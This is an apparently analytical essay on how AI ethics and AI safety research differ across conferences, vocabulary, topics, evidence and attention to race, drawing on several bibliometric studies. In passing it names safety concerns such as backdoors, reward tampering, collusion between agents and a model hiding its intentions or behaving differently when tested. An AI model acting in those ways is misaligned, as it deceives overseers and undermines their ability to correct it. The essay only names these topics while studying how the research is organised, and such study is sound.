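Researchers who never write together or cite each other may still publish at the same conferences. Silva and Oduro counted ethics and safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. They call seven mainstream: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI in machine learning, and ACL, EMNLP and NAACL in natural language processing. The other three specialise in ethics: FAccT, AIES and the much smaller EAAMO (the ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization).

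Of the 2,182 safety papers, 97.1 percent appeared at mainstream conferences and 63 appeared at ethics conferences. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 65.8 percent appeared at mainstream conferences. The two fields therefore share the mainstream conferences, but ethics also has its own, which publish few safety papers.

### Growth in numbers and in shares

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in papers | Growth in share |
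| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times | |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times | 13 times |

The ten conferences nearly tripled in size, so a subject whose share of papers stayed the same would have nearly tripled its paper count too. If ethics had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 920 papers in 2025, roughly 600 more than in 2020. The actual increase was 895, so about two thirds of it came from the growth of the conferences. Shares correct for this growth, and the ethics share stayed between 5 and 7 percent in rounded figures.

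Shares can mislead as well, because they depend on how many papers are written on other topics. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason and choose, "almost disappeared" from safety research. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent, but the number of papers rose from about six to about eight.

The overall share of ethics papers also depends on the size of the ethics conferences, which supplied 3.5 percent of all papers in 2022 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Since more than four in five of their papers are about ethics, this decline alone would have lowered the field's share by about one percentage point.

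Safety grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Its share rose thirteenfold over the whole period, but that ratio depends heavily on the second stage of the classification, which removed papers that treat safety as a side note. Silva and Oduro report that this stage lowered both fields' shares by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, and they conclude that a lenient first stage did not create the trend. They are right about the size of the rise, which is about six percentage points with or without the second stage. However, adding 1.5 points to the shares for the first and last years makes the rise only fourfold, from about 2 to about 8 percent. Some of the 2020 papers that the second stage removed had probably been included by mistake, because the first model was told to keep doubtful cases. But the two language models also agreed least on the second stage.

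In 2025, safety overtook ethics by 69 papers. Its lead at the mainstream conferences was much larger, at 1,255 papers to 836, but ethics had another 377 at its own conferences. Both leads depend on counting interpretability as safety. Interpretability and related work made up 32.5 percent of that year's safety papers, or about 417. Without them, safety would have been about 350 papers behind ethics overall and roughly level with it at the mainstream conferences. It would still have grown from about 15 papers in 2020 to about 865 in 2025.

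### Safety papers at the ethics conferences

Silva and Oduro write that safety research "barely enters" the ethics conferences. Sixty-three papers in six years, about ten a year across three conferences, seems very few, but these conferences are small. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,286 main-track papers in 2025, three times as many as all three ethics conferences accepted in six years. The next table uses the published totals to adjust for this difference.

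| | All papers | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream conferences | 67,582 | about 2,780 (4.1%) | 2,119 (3.1%) |
| Ethics conferences | 1,708 | about 1,445 (85%) | 63 (3.7%) |

Mainstream conferences published 97.5 percent of all the papers, so the 97.1 percent figure isn't evidence that safety researchers avoid ethics conferences. A paper at an ethics conference is slightly more likely to be about safety than one at a mainstream conference. If safety papers had been spread across the ten conferences in proportion to each conference's size, about 54 would have appeared at the ethics conferences, fewer than the actual 63.

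Counting only papers about ethics or safety changes the result. Safety then accounts for 43 percent of the papers at mainstream conferences and 4 percent at ethics conferences. This comparison better shows whether ethics conferences serve as a meeting place for both fields, and they clearly don't. The asymmetry comes mostly from ethics papers, which are heavily concentrated at three small conferences, while safety papers are spread almost evenly.

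The count of 63 also depends on the rule that each paper gets only one class. *Rethinking AI Safety*, a 2025 FAccT paper by Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, uses the history of road safety to argue for a community-based idea of AI safety. Silva and Oduro class it as ethics. A 2020 AIES paper draws on Indigenous theories of knowledge to discuss the control of artificial general intelligence, and they class it as safety. Another judge might have classed either paper the other way.

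Safety papers are a small minority at ethics conferences, perhaps because safety researchers rarely submit to them or because reviewers reject what they send. Submission figures would help distinguish between these explanations, but the study covers only accepted papers.

As safety research has grown, the share of ethics papers published at ethics conferences has fallen, from 40 percent in 2020–2022 to 32 percent in 2023–2025. Part of the fall came from faster growth at the mainstream conferences, which would have lowered the share to about 37 percent even if ethics had kept the same proportion of papers at each type of conference. The rest reflects an increase in ethics' share of papers at the mainstream conferences. Silva and Oduro note that this share "fell to 4.2%" in 2025, but that fall was from a peak in 2023 or 2024, and their other figures imply an average below 4 percent in 2020–2022.

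Research on race is more concentrated at the three ethics conferences than ethics research as a whole. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, 139 (55 percent) appeared there, compared with 34 percent of all ethics papers. The language processing conferences published 85 and the machine learning conferences 30. Both of these groups are labeled "mainstream," but race-focused papers make up about 5 percent of the ethics and safety papers at the language processing conferences and about 1 percent at the machine learning conferences.

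### What sharing a conference shows

Two papers at the same conference have passed through the same review system, and their authors can meet there without a special trip. A shared conference therefore makes contact easier, but it isn't evidence that contact takes place, especially at conferences with thousands of papers.

A random sample of 50 papers from the mainstream conferences of 2025 would have included about two on ethics and three on safety. A sample of the same size from that year's ethics conferences would have included about 41 on ethics and three on safety. An ethicist who attended only ethics conferences would therefore have come across safety papers about as often as someone at a mainstream conference. Because people choose papers by subject, they would have come across the other field even less often than random sampling implies at both kinds of conference.

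Safety researchers at the mainstream conferences also see only some kinds of ethics research. Silva and Oduro found that privacy accounts for almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML. FAccT and AIES publish more on governance, participation and accountability, which rarely appear at the machine learning conferences. A safety researcher who reads only the ethics papers at NeurIPS could therefore learn little about how people affected by a system can challenge it.

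Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how groups can share a venue but talk past one another, for instance in parallel tracks that never meet or on panels where each side states its priorities and avoids the hard questions. They present this as one possible relationship and do not measure how often it happens at conferences.

Roytburg and Miller's network provides indirect evidence that publishing at the same conferences isn't enough to connect the two fields. At least 4,202 of the 6,442 papers in the network come from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the language processing venues, all of which publish work from both fields, yet ties between papers stay within one field more often than chance would predict. But Roytburg and Miller don't break the ties down by conference, so some of that separation could come from FAccT and AIES.

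The best evidence that a conference can bring disciplines together comes from FAccT. Laufer and colleagues asked people connected with the conference how far it had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines, and the average answer was 3.95 on a five-point scale. Respondents were less positive about how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review, giving an average answer of 3.11. Only 60 of the 918 people invited by email took part, and they may have been more attached to the conference than most. The first question was about disciplines such as law and computer science, so a good score is not evidence of exchange with AI safety.

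### How FAccT's community described its own conference

Laufer and colleagues coded 224 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021, including short abstracts, and allowed each paper several topics. Fairness came up in 69 percent of them, and transparency and accountability in 26 percent each. After an initial reading, the researchers added a fourth topic, long-term impact, which covered 17 percent. The most common subject under it was trust and disinformation, rather than the catastrophic risk its name may suggest.

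They also sorted the conference's papers into groups, along with the works those papers cite and the works that cite them. The ten largest groups included fairness in machine learning, explainability, biased word embeddings, and privacy and security. None was about alignment or loss of control.

This was before safety research grew. In 2020, Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers at all ten conferences, so FAccT could hardly have published many. FAccT did publish technical work that might have made safety researchers feel they belonged there. Laufer and colleagues classed 61 percent of its papers as science and engineering and 30 percent as humanities, social sciences or arts. Some community members complained that mathematical definitions of fairness were crowding out work on governance.

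In the survey, Laufer and colleagues asked which values the conference should address besides fairness, accountability and transparency. The 36 people who answered named 19 values, including safety, privacy, solidarity and sustainability. The mention of safety is a sign of openness, although "safety" in such a list may not mean the research field.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 papers from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, over the same period. They assessed whether each paper dealt with concrete uses or people's experiences, whether it considered harm to marginalised groups, and whether it named those groups. Two people annotated 91 percent of the papers, with kappas between 0.91 and 0.93. The researchers judged the attention to marginalised groups to be "shallow", even where a paper's goals were commendable. Publication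 at an ethics conference therefore did not guarantee the close attention to affected people that the ethics community values.

Birhane and colleagues are also wary of abstract philosophical ethics. They warn that it can drift towards hypothetical questions, such as "threats from super-intelligence", and that harms to actual people may be overlooked. They describe AI ethics as a field of competing and sometimes contradictory aims, so their view doesn't necessarily represent that of every reviewer at FAccT. If many reviewers shared it, papers on superintelligence would be hard to publish there.

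### What conference data leave out

Both fields publish a great deal outside conference proceedings. Silva and Oduro leave out preprints, journals, workshops and industry reports, but plan to add journals and workshops later. Roytburg and Miller exclude preprints because searching all of them would be infeasible without following links from one researcher to the next, and a sample chosen that way would distort a study of those same links. Their reason is sound, but the omission still affects what the maps can show.

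**Preprints and laboratory reports.** Conference data probably miss much of the safety work on the most extreme risks. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 are mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that catastrophic risk is almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed output, but the count would also be low if researchers published that work elsewhere. For dangerous capabilities, Silva and Oduro themselves cite a preprint, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues.

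Including preprints would probably make the fields look further apart by venue, because more safety research would fall outside the conferences they share. A company report with 100 authors also adds 4,950 ties to an unweighted co-authorship network. A few such reports could noticeably lower homophily in co-authorship if their authors came from both fields, but would raise it if they all worked on safety.

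**Forum posts.** *Unintentional AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues in which "about half" of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The post presents this as a sign that safety researchers may publish much of their work there. The figure may not apply to everyone Silva and Oduro count as a safety researcher, since people who test chatbots for a language processing conference don't necessarily belong to the forum's community.

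*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, mapped alignment writing from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong, the preprint server arXiv, blogs and reports. The researchers found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, though some pieces appeared in both.

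Leaving out the forums changes which kind of safety research gets counted. Conference data contain only 37 papers on agent foundations, and *Researching Alignment Research* suggests that the forum is the more natural place to look for such theory. Adding forum posts would make the fields look further apart by venue, unless ethicists use the same forums. It would probably affect co-authorship less, because a post with one author adds no ties and posts by alignment teams would mostly add ties within safety. Researchers from the two fields may also interact in the discussion under a post, which co-authorship networks don't record.

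Excluding journals probably omits more ethics research than safety research, because ethics draws on law, medicine and the social sciences. Silva and Oduro build their argument partly on Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 evidence that language models make racist judgements about people based on their dialect, but their counts exclude that paper because it appeared in *Nature*. Adding journals would place more ethics research outside the shared conferences and widen the gap by venue. It might also put ethics back ahead of safety in 2025, since the difference was only 69 papers. It is uncertain whether the co-authorship gap would widen or narrow, because journals may also contain joint papers that the conferences lack.

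Most of the workshop, dataset and Findings papers that Silva and Oduro left out belong to events where both fields already publish, so including them would tend to make the fields look closer by venue. The effect of workshops is harder to predict, because a small meeting on one problem could introduce researchers who would never find each other among 5,000 papers, or each field could hold its own workshops. Roytburg and Miller include Findings and the workshops that appear in the proceedings, but they don't report homophily for them separately.

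### A conference for both fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the launch of IASEAI, whose conference is meant for both communities, as a sign that people are trying to bridge the fields. Roytburg and Miller welcome the conference as a first act of unification, but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics topics into separate tracks.

None of the three main mappings includes IASEAI among its venues. This probably makes the fields look further apart, since a conference designed for both should attract people who want to work across them. The effect is likely to be small for now. Roytburg and Miller's article is on pages 650 to 663 of the conference's July 2026 proceedings. If the articles before it are about as long, the volume contains roughly 50 papers, compared with 6,442 in Roytburg and Miller's corpus.

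Roytburg and Miller want IASEAI to go further by holding joint tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, and by using reviewers from both fields. With mixed review panels, each paper would have to make sense to someone from the other field, which shared conferences alone don't require. Compulsory co-authorship might also help, but it would make later network studies harder to interpret. Some new ties would exist only because they were required, and homophily would fall even if the authors went back to their own fields afterwards.

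## Vocabulary, topics and kinds of evidence

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety papers share many topics. Silva and Oduro found that researchers in the two fields name different harms and rely on different evidence. Both findings can be true because papers on the same topic can address different questions.

### Finding distinctive words

Listing the commonest words in each field would not separate them, since "model" and "data" would top both lists. A log-odds ratio picks out words that one field uses much more than the other. Suppose a word occurs *a* times among the *N* words of an ethics corpus and *b* times among the *M* words of a safety corpus. Then

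log-odds ratio = ln[*a* / (*N* − *a*)] − ln[*b* / (*M* − *b*)]

A positive value means the word is more common in ethics research, a negative value means it is more common in safety research, and zero means both fields use it equally often.

This simple version handles rare words badly. If a word never occurs in one of the corpora, its ratio is infinite, and *ThaiTrees* (2026), which compares the vocabulary of different kinds of Thai text, warns that the ratio is inflated for rare words in general. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a method that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn set out in *Fightin’ Words* (2008). As *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) applies it, the method adds a small constant α to every count, so that no count is zero:

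δ = ln[(*a* + α) / (*N* + α₀ − *a* − α)] − ln[(*b* + α) / (*M* + α₀ − *b* − α)]

Here α₀ is α times the number of different words in the vocabulary. Dividing δ by its standard deviation gives a z-score, which is small when the ratio rests on only a few occurrences. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) gives an approximation for the variance, which leads to

z = δ / √(1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α))

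In an invented example, two corpora have 100,000 words each and a vocabulary of 10,000 different words, and α = 0.5, so α₀ is 5,000. If "fairness" occurs 500 times in the ethics corpus and 50 times in the safety corpus, its odds are 500.5/104,499.5 in ethics and 50.5/104,949.5 in safety. The first is about ten times the second, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.30.

| Word | Ethics | Safety | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
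| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fairness | 500 | 50 | 2.30 | 15.6 |
| parole | 6 | 0 | 2.57 | 1.7 |
| model | 900 | 1,000 | −0.11 | −2.3 |

"Parole" has a higher ratio than "fairness", but its z-score falls short of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. "Model" passes the threshold even though safety authors use it only 11 percent more often. Readers need both columns because a very common word can have a large z-score even when the difference in use is small.

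Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh plot each word's ratio against how often it occurs, so readers can see which words are rare and give them less weight. (They call the measure a log-likelihood ratio in the text, which usually means a different statistic, but label it a log-odds ratio on the graph.) The words found almost only in ethics papers concern racial disparity, injustice, education, facial recognition and recourse, meaning a person's ability to get an automated decision changed. Those found almost only in safety papers concern catastrophic risk, software bugs, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and errors on inputs unlike the training data. Among words that both fields use, those about bias and fairness are more common in ethics papers, and those about reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and robustness are more common in safety papers.

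The result for robustness is partly an artifact of how the papers were found, because "robust" was one of the search terms used to find about a fifth of the safety papers. This doesn't explain the results for "catastrophic" or "backdoor".

Word counts are also unreliable because "alignment" has several meanings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found it used for the direction of gradients (the adjustments made to a model during training) and for agreement between a model's decisions and a person's. If one paper used "transparency" and another used "interpretability" for the same method, a word count would treat them as papers on different subjects.

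### Labelling each paper twice

To compare topics more directly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses. The ethics lists contain 60 specific risks and 79 remedies, and the safety lists contain 56 risks and 70 remedies. One of the two researchers labelled every paper twice from its title and abstract, first using only the lists for the paper's own field, then using the lists for both fields. A paper could receive up to three labels. The researcher saw the papers in random order and shuffled the categories for each one.

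When an ethics paper received a label from the safety list, such as "jailbreaking", that counted as evidence that the fields share the topic. Even among disengaged papers, which never discuss the other field's positions, 17 percent of the labels on ethics papers and 28 percent of those on safety papers came from the other field's list. If labels had been picked at random from the combined lists, about half would have. By this measure, papers mostly keep to their own field's topics, but many disengaged papers still share topics with the other field.

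These percentages depend on how the researchers worded the lists, because several categories appear in both fields' lists. Both include jailbreaking, machine unlearning (making a model forget something) and constitutional methods, which train a chatbot to follow written principles. An ethics paper on jailbreaking counts as an overlap only if the annotator chooses the safety version of the category, and a second annotator might choose differently.

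The shared risks are more informative than the percentages, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe what each field does with them.

| Shared risk | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque systems | People get no explanation of a decision, or one they can't use | Researchers can't understand, monitor or control a model |
| Weak benchmarks | Tests miss unfair outcomes | Tests miss poor performance, misuse or uncontrollable capabilities |
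| Poor governance | Nobody is liable or accountable | Systems are not reliable throughout their lives |
| Undocumented data | Training data include copyrighted, illegal or abusive material | Data affect what a model can do, memorise and generalise |
| Distribution shift | A system stops being fair when conditions change | A system stops working well when conditions change |
| Malicious use | Impersonation, immoral commands to robots and, more recently, jailbreaking | Jailbreaking, data poisoning and other attacks |

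Ethics and safety research can share a risk but give it different amounts of attention. The annotator used the ethics list's six categories of malicious use 33 times in total, and the safety list's six categories of adversarial attack 314 times. The annotator never used the ethics category for inciting violence.

Attention to auditing is much more balanced. The ethics category for internal and external audits came up 153 times, and the safety category for risk assessments and audits came up 150 times. Ethics researchers have developed tests for bias and standard documents that describe datasets (datasheets) and models (model cards), while safety researchers write risk assessments and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

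The other large remedies that the two fields share are methods for explaining AI systems and methods for learning human values. Both fields use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a result, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

The lists of exclusive topics deserve more caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name unequal climate impacts and the algorithmic management of workers as mostly exclusive to ethics, and unsafe exploration, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves), collusion between AI agents and tampering with an agent's reward signal as mostly exclusive to safety. Some of these are common, such as unsafe exploration, with 138 labels, but reward tampering has only 3. If three papers were each equally likely to fall in either corpus, all three would be safety papers one time in eight. A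 topic this rare is therefore weak evidence of a divide, even if it appears in only one field.

They also write that participatory methods, in which affected people help to design a system, are almost entirely absent from safety research, but elsewhere they write that both fields consider it critical to ask stakeholders for their safety requirements. The difference seems to be one of degree, since the ethics list has 290 labels for participatory design and the safety list has 29 for consulting stakeholders. The real difference may be larger than these counts indicate, because people have less influence when they are consulted than when they help with the design.

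### One term, two kinds of work

Researchers in both fields care about interpretability, but they usually want explanations for different people. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an ethics researcher might look for an explanation the applicant can use, such as that she would have been accepted with a slightly higher income. The explanation succeeds if she can understand it, challenge the decision or change the outcome.

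A safety researcher is more likely to ask which internal components produce a behaviour. She might look for the parts of a chatbot that recognise dangerous requests, switch them off and check whether the chatbot stops refusing. Her explanation succeeds if it predicts what switching them off will do. The loan applicant, who needs advice about income, couldn't use a diagram of those components, and such advice wouldn't show whether a model is hiding its intentions.

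Silva and Oduro count only 31 ethics papers on explanations for affected people, compared with 761 safety papers on interpretability, although they put much other research on explanation in their reliability class. Only 2 percent of the interpretability abstracts mention harm to people. The fields sometimes share methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that both use autoencoders, which are networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. Ethics researchers use them to study bias in a model's representations, while safety researchers use them to find concepts people can interpret.

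Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the most striking overlap between the fields may be learning values from people. In safety research, the usual methods are inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the second method, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

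Suppose six of ten raters prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and four prefer a gentle one. Many safety researchers would ask whether the reward model predicts that split, and whether the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Many ethics researchers would ask questions that remain open even if the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, such as who the raters are, whether any are patients, and whether the six should outvote the four.

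The two fields' topics partly overlap. The safety list has a category for normative work on value alignment and on corrigibility, which concerns whether a system accepts correction. The annotator used this category 81 times, compared with 122 times for reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning, and 24 times for learning from several stakeholders or agents. The ethics label for eliciting people's preferences and values was used 114 times, so some ethics papers develop methods rather than criticise them. In this area, the fields disagree more about which step needs the most work than about the subject itself.

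### Which harms the abstracts mention

Silva and Oduro used a language model to check whether each title and abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. The model identified such a mention in 246 of 2,182 safety papers (11.3 percent) and 3,286 of 4,226 ethics papers (77.8 percent).

Under the coding rule, a paper didn't count as mentioning harm to people if it referred only to catastrophic risk or to harmful content in general. A paper warning that AI could kill everyone would therefore not count. The 11.3 percent figure is a fair measure of how often safety abstracts discuss harms such as discrimination or privacy loss, but it isn't evidence that the other 88.7 percent have no concern for people.

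Part of the gap also comes from how Silva and Oduro defined the fields. They put papers about harm to people and groups in the ethics class, so a paper about harm to a particular group would usually have been classed as ethics before anyone counted mentions of harm. It is therefore surprising that more than a fifth of ethics abstracts mention no such harm.

The share varies greatly within safety research:

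| Safety topic | Abstracts that mention harm to people |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 2% |
| Scalable oversight | 5% |
| Safeguards | 8% |
| Alignment training | 17% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | 22% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 26% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 46% |

Because more than a third of the safety papers are about interpretability, that topic pulls the average down. Without it, the share would be about 16 percent. That is still far below the figure for ethics, but it suggests that the subject of a paper matters as well as the field it belongs to. (The 46 percent for auditing is based on only 13 papers.)

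For this label, the results from Silva and Oduro's second model matched the first model's for 85 percent of papers, with a kappa of 0.70. One author reviewed 32 of the disagreements and sided with the first model in 25. Errors on this scale could noticeably change the 11.3 percent figure, but they couldn't produce a gap of 66 percentage points.

The model also recorded whether each abstract described harm in ethics vocabulary, safety vocabulary or both. Of the safety papers, 5.3 percent used only ethics vocabulary and 3.5 percent used both, so 8.8 percent used at least some ethics vocabulary. Another 37 percent described no harm, which leaves about 54 percent that used only safety vocabulary.

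In Silva and Oduro's summary, safety papers name what the model does, while ethics papers name who is affected. Their lists of frequent terms fit the first half of this summary better than the second. The safety terms include "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", which concern a model or its attackers. The ethics terms are "privacy", "bias", "fairness", "unfair", "groups", "social" and "sensitive", and most of these describe a kind of wrong without identifying who suffers it.

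### What counts as evidence

Silva and Oduro also coded the methods and evidence in each abstract. A paper could have several labels, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

| Method or evidence | Safety | Ethics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
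| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Both fields mostly measure performance with automated metrics, such as a score on a test set, and 94 percent of safety papers use them. The largest difference is in the study of model internals, which is about 17 times as common in safety. Human studies are about ten times as common in ethics, but nine in ten ethics papers don't report one.

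The 1 percent figure may also understate how much safety research involves people. The codebook has a separate category for human evaluation, but the published comparison leaves it out. A safety paper in which people rate a chatbot's answers might belong in that category without counting as a human study. Silva and Oduro don't report how well their two models agreed on methods or evidence, so the smaller percentages are uncertain.

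Conferences probably explain some of the difference, since the ethics conferences publish social science but few safety papers. The 10.5 percent for human studies is about 444 ethics papers, few enough that most could have come from the ethics conferences. Comparing only NeurIPS papers, for example, would show whether the two fields use different evidence when they face the same reviewers.

Whatever its cause, the difference in evidence affects what researchers can learn. A benchmark can show that a medical chatbot gives worse answers to questions written in one dialect, but not whether patients follow those answers or whether a clinic has a nurse who catches the mistakes. Interviews with patients won't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is testing it.

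Silva and Oduro connect this to race by examining the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities. Of these, 21 percent use evidence from participants, 19 percent use deployed systems and 14 percent use audits. All three shares are well above those for ethics as a whole. Silva and Oduro also write that most of the research documenting harm to Black communities uses these kinds of evidence. The three shares total 54 percent, so their claim is true only if hardly any of the papers used more than one kind.

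### Race in safety research

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race in their abstracts. Six of these mention it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none makes it the central topic. None of the safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. Race was not a substantial subject in any of the 91 papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness. Silva and Oduro found this absence the most telling, because their definition of that topic includes biased and unfair outputs.

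They interpret these results through the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist. Wynter argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity, and defined him by contrast with Black and Indigenous people. Silva and Oduro apply this to the scope of AI safety. In their view, a field that claims to protect humanity must decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe, and it ends up classifying harms to Black people, however severe, as bias.

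Silva and Oduro support this with the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Most of these set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. The two exceptions they name are NVIDIA's framework, under which unlawful discrimination at scale triggers a review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. They conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than on how severe the harm is, and that safety can't be achieved while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed.

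Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the count of eight is limited as evidence because their rules normally assign research on social bias to ethics. A paper on racist chatbot answers would therefore usually count as ethics before anyone checked whether safety papers discuss race. They say they want to know where research falls under the definition that companies use, not whether race "really" belongs to safety. They base their argument on three measures that they describe as independent of the class label.

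One measure is how often safety papers mention race at all. It isn't independent of the class labels, since they determine which papers count as safety papers. It still carries some information, because a paper about jailbreaking could mention race in passing without being labeled an ethics paper, and almost none do.

Another piece of evidence is the vocabulary that each abstract uses for racial harm. Of the 254 race-focused papers, 245 describe the harm only in ethics terms, 3 use safety terms, alone or with ethics terms, and 6 use neither. This is better evidence because it covers papers from both classes. But the model that coded the vocabulary had each paper's class in its prompt, which may have influenced the coding. Racial harm is also hard to describe without words such as "bias" or "discrimination", which belong to the ethics vocabulary, so few abstracts were likely to use only safety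 terms, whatever their authors thought about safety.

Venue is the most independent of the three, since a conference's name doesn't depend on a classifier. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. But the sample still depends on the classification, because Silva and Oduro coded race only in papers they had already classified as ethics or safety. A study of a face recognition program's accuracy on different skin tones would be missing if the model had classified it as reliability.

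Silva and Oduro's most persuasive examples are papers about methods meant to make language models safer. Researchers found that removing toxic language from models, filtering hate speech and training models to follow human preferences can all harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro classify these methods as safety interventions, and point out that the papers still present the harm as an ethics problem. Preference training is a strong example. Hate-speech filtering is more doubtful because both fields have a claim to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for example, list hate-speech detection as an ethics remedy.

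Safety abstracts rarely mention race, but they also rarely mention people in general, and some of the published figures can help separate the two. Of the 450 papers that mention race, 442 are ethics papers. Race comes up in 10.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.4 percent of safety papers, a ratio of about 28. But ethics abstracts are also about seven times as likely to mention any harm to people. If every paper that mentions race also mentions such harm, race comes up in 13 percent of the ethics papers that mention harm to people and 3 percent of the safety papers that do, a ratio of about four.

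Much of the gap therefore goes along with safety research's general lack of attention to present harms to people, and the rest is in the direction we would expect from the sorting rules. Silva and Oduro's argument could still hold, since Wynter's critique could apply to both the choice of rules and the inattention. But the counts can't establish why race is absent. Their codebook has no equivalent fields for gender, religion or disability. If safety papers discussed women or disabled people much more often than Black people, that would be stronger evidence that attention depends on who is harmed.

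### What abstracts leave out

All of these labels come from titles and abstracts alone. Abstracts summarize what the authors consider most important, so they tend to omit secondary topics.

Relying on abstracts probably exaggerates the difference between the fields. Harm to people is usually the main subject of an ethics paper, so the abstract will mention it, but in a safety paper it is more often a side issue. Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot resists jailbreaking, and her appendix reports that racist requests succeed more often than others. If her abstract gives only the overall success rate, the paper counts as unrelated to race. Differences in evidence are probably exaggerated too, because an abstract with room for one result will often give the benchmark score and omit the small study with volunteers.

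A language model can also miss what an abstract implies. Silva and Oduro's study did not count phrases such as "dark-skinned patients" as naming a Black community. One of the authors reviewed disagreements between the two models on this label and found four errors by the study, each a failure to count a paper that it should have. Silva and Oduro therefore treat their count of 77 papers that name Black communities as a minimum.

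About 40 percent of the safety papers studied by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh refer to AI ethics in the full text, while 8.8 percent of the safety abstracts studied by Silva and Oduro use ethics vocabulary. This gap suggests that safety papers often refer to ethics in parts that their abstracts don't summarise, but it doesn't measure how much abstracts omit, because the two figures come from different papers and measure different things.

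Silva and Oduro plan to recode a sample of papers from their full texts. This would find more mentions of harm, but some would be incidental. Many authors add a paragraph on the possible social effects of their work, and they may mention discrimination there even when their experiments have nothing to do with it. Recording where each mention occurs would help separate such remarks from research on the harm itself.

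## Whether language models are bringing the fields together

Titles and abstracts in AI ethics and AI safety have grown more alike over the years, according to an embedding comparison by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Many papers in both fields are now about large language models. The data support the claim that the fields increasingly study the same systems, but not the stronger claim that language models are bringing them together. Nobody seems to have published yearly figures on whether researchers in the two fields cite each other or write together more often than before.

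| Claim | Data that would test it | What exists year by year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fields study the same systems | The kind of system in each paper | Topic shares within each field; embeddings, indirectly |
| They use the same ideas | The concerns and methods in each paper | How often safety abstracts mention harm to people, for two periods |
| Their members cite or write with each other | Reference lists and author lists | Nothing that compares the two fields |

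Any of these can change without the others. Two researchers might test the same chatbot, one for sexism in its career advice and the other for deception, and never read each other's work.

The figures on contact between the fields can't show a trend because they pool the years. The only yearly series Roytburg and Miller plot is the number of papers, so their homophily of 83.1 percent could be the average of a gap that is closing or widening. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of papers that refer to the other field also combines all years.

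### What the yearly comparison measures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh computed their embeddings from titles and abstracts with SentenceBERT, a language model built for comparing texts. Besides the average over all pairs of ethics and safety papers from the same year, they plotted two others:

- the similarity of that year's safety papers to the average embedding of the whole ethics corpus;
- the similarity of that year's ethics papers to the average embedding of the whole safety corpus.

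They report that the fields are becoming more similar, and that safety papers are moving towards the ethics average rather than the reverse. They suggest that the fields may be converging in meaning, with safety becoming more like ethics.

They are cautious about it. The graph is in their supplement, among exploratory figures that helped them draw up their lists of risks and remedies but played no other part in their argument. They also warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, which would raise similarity whatever the papers were about.

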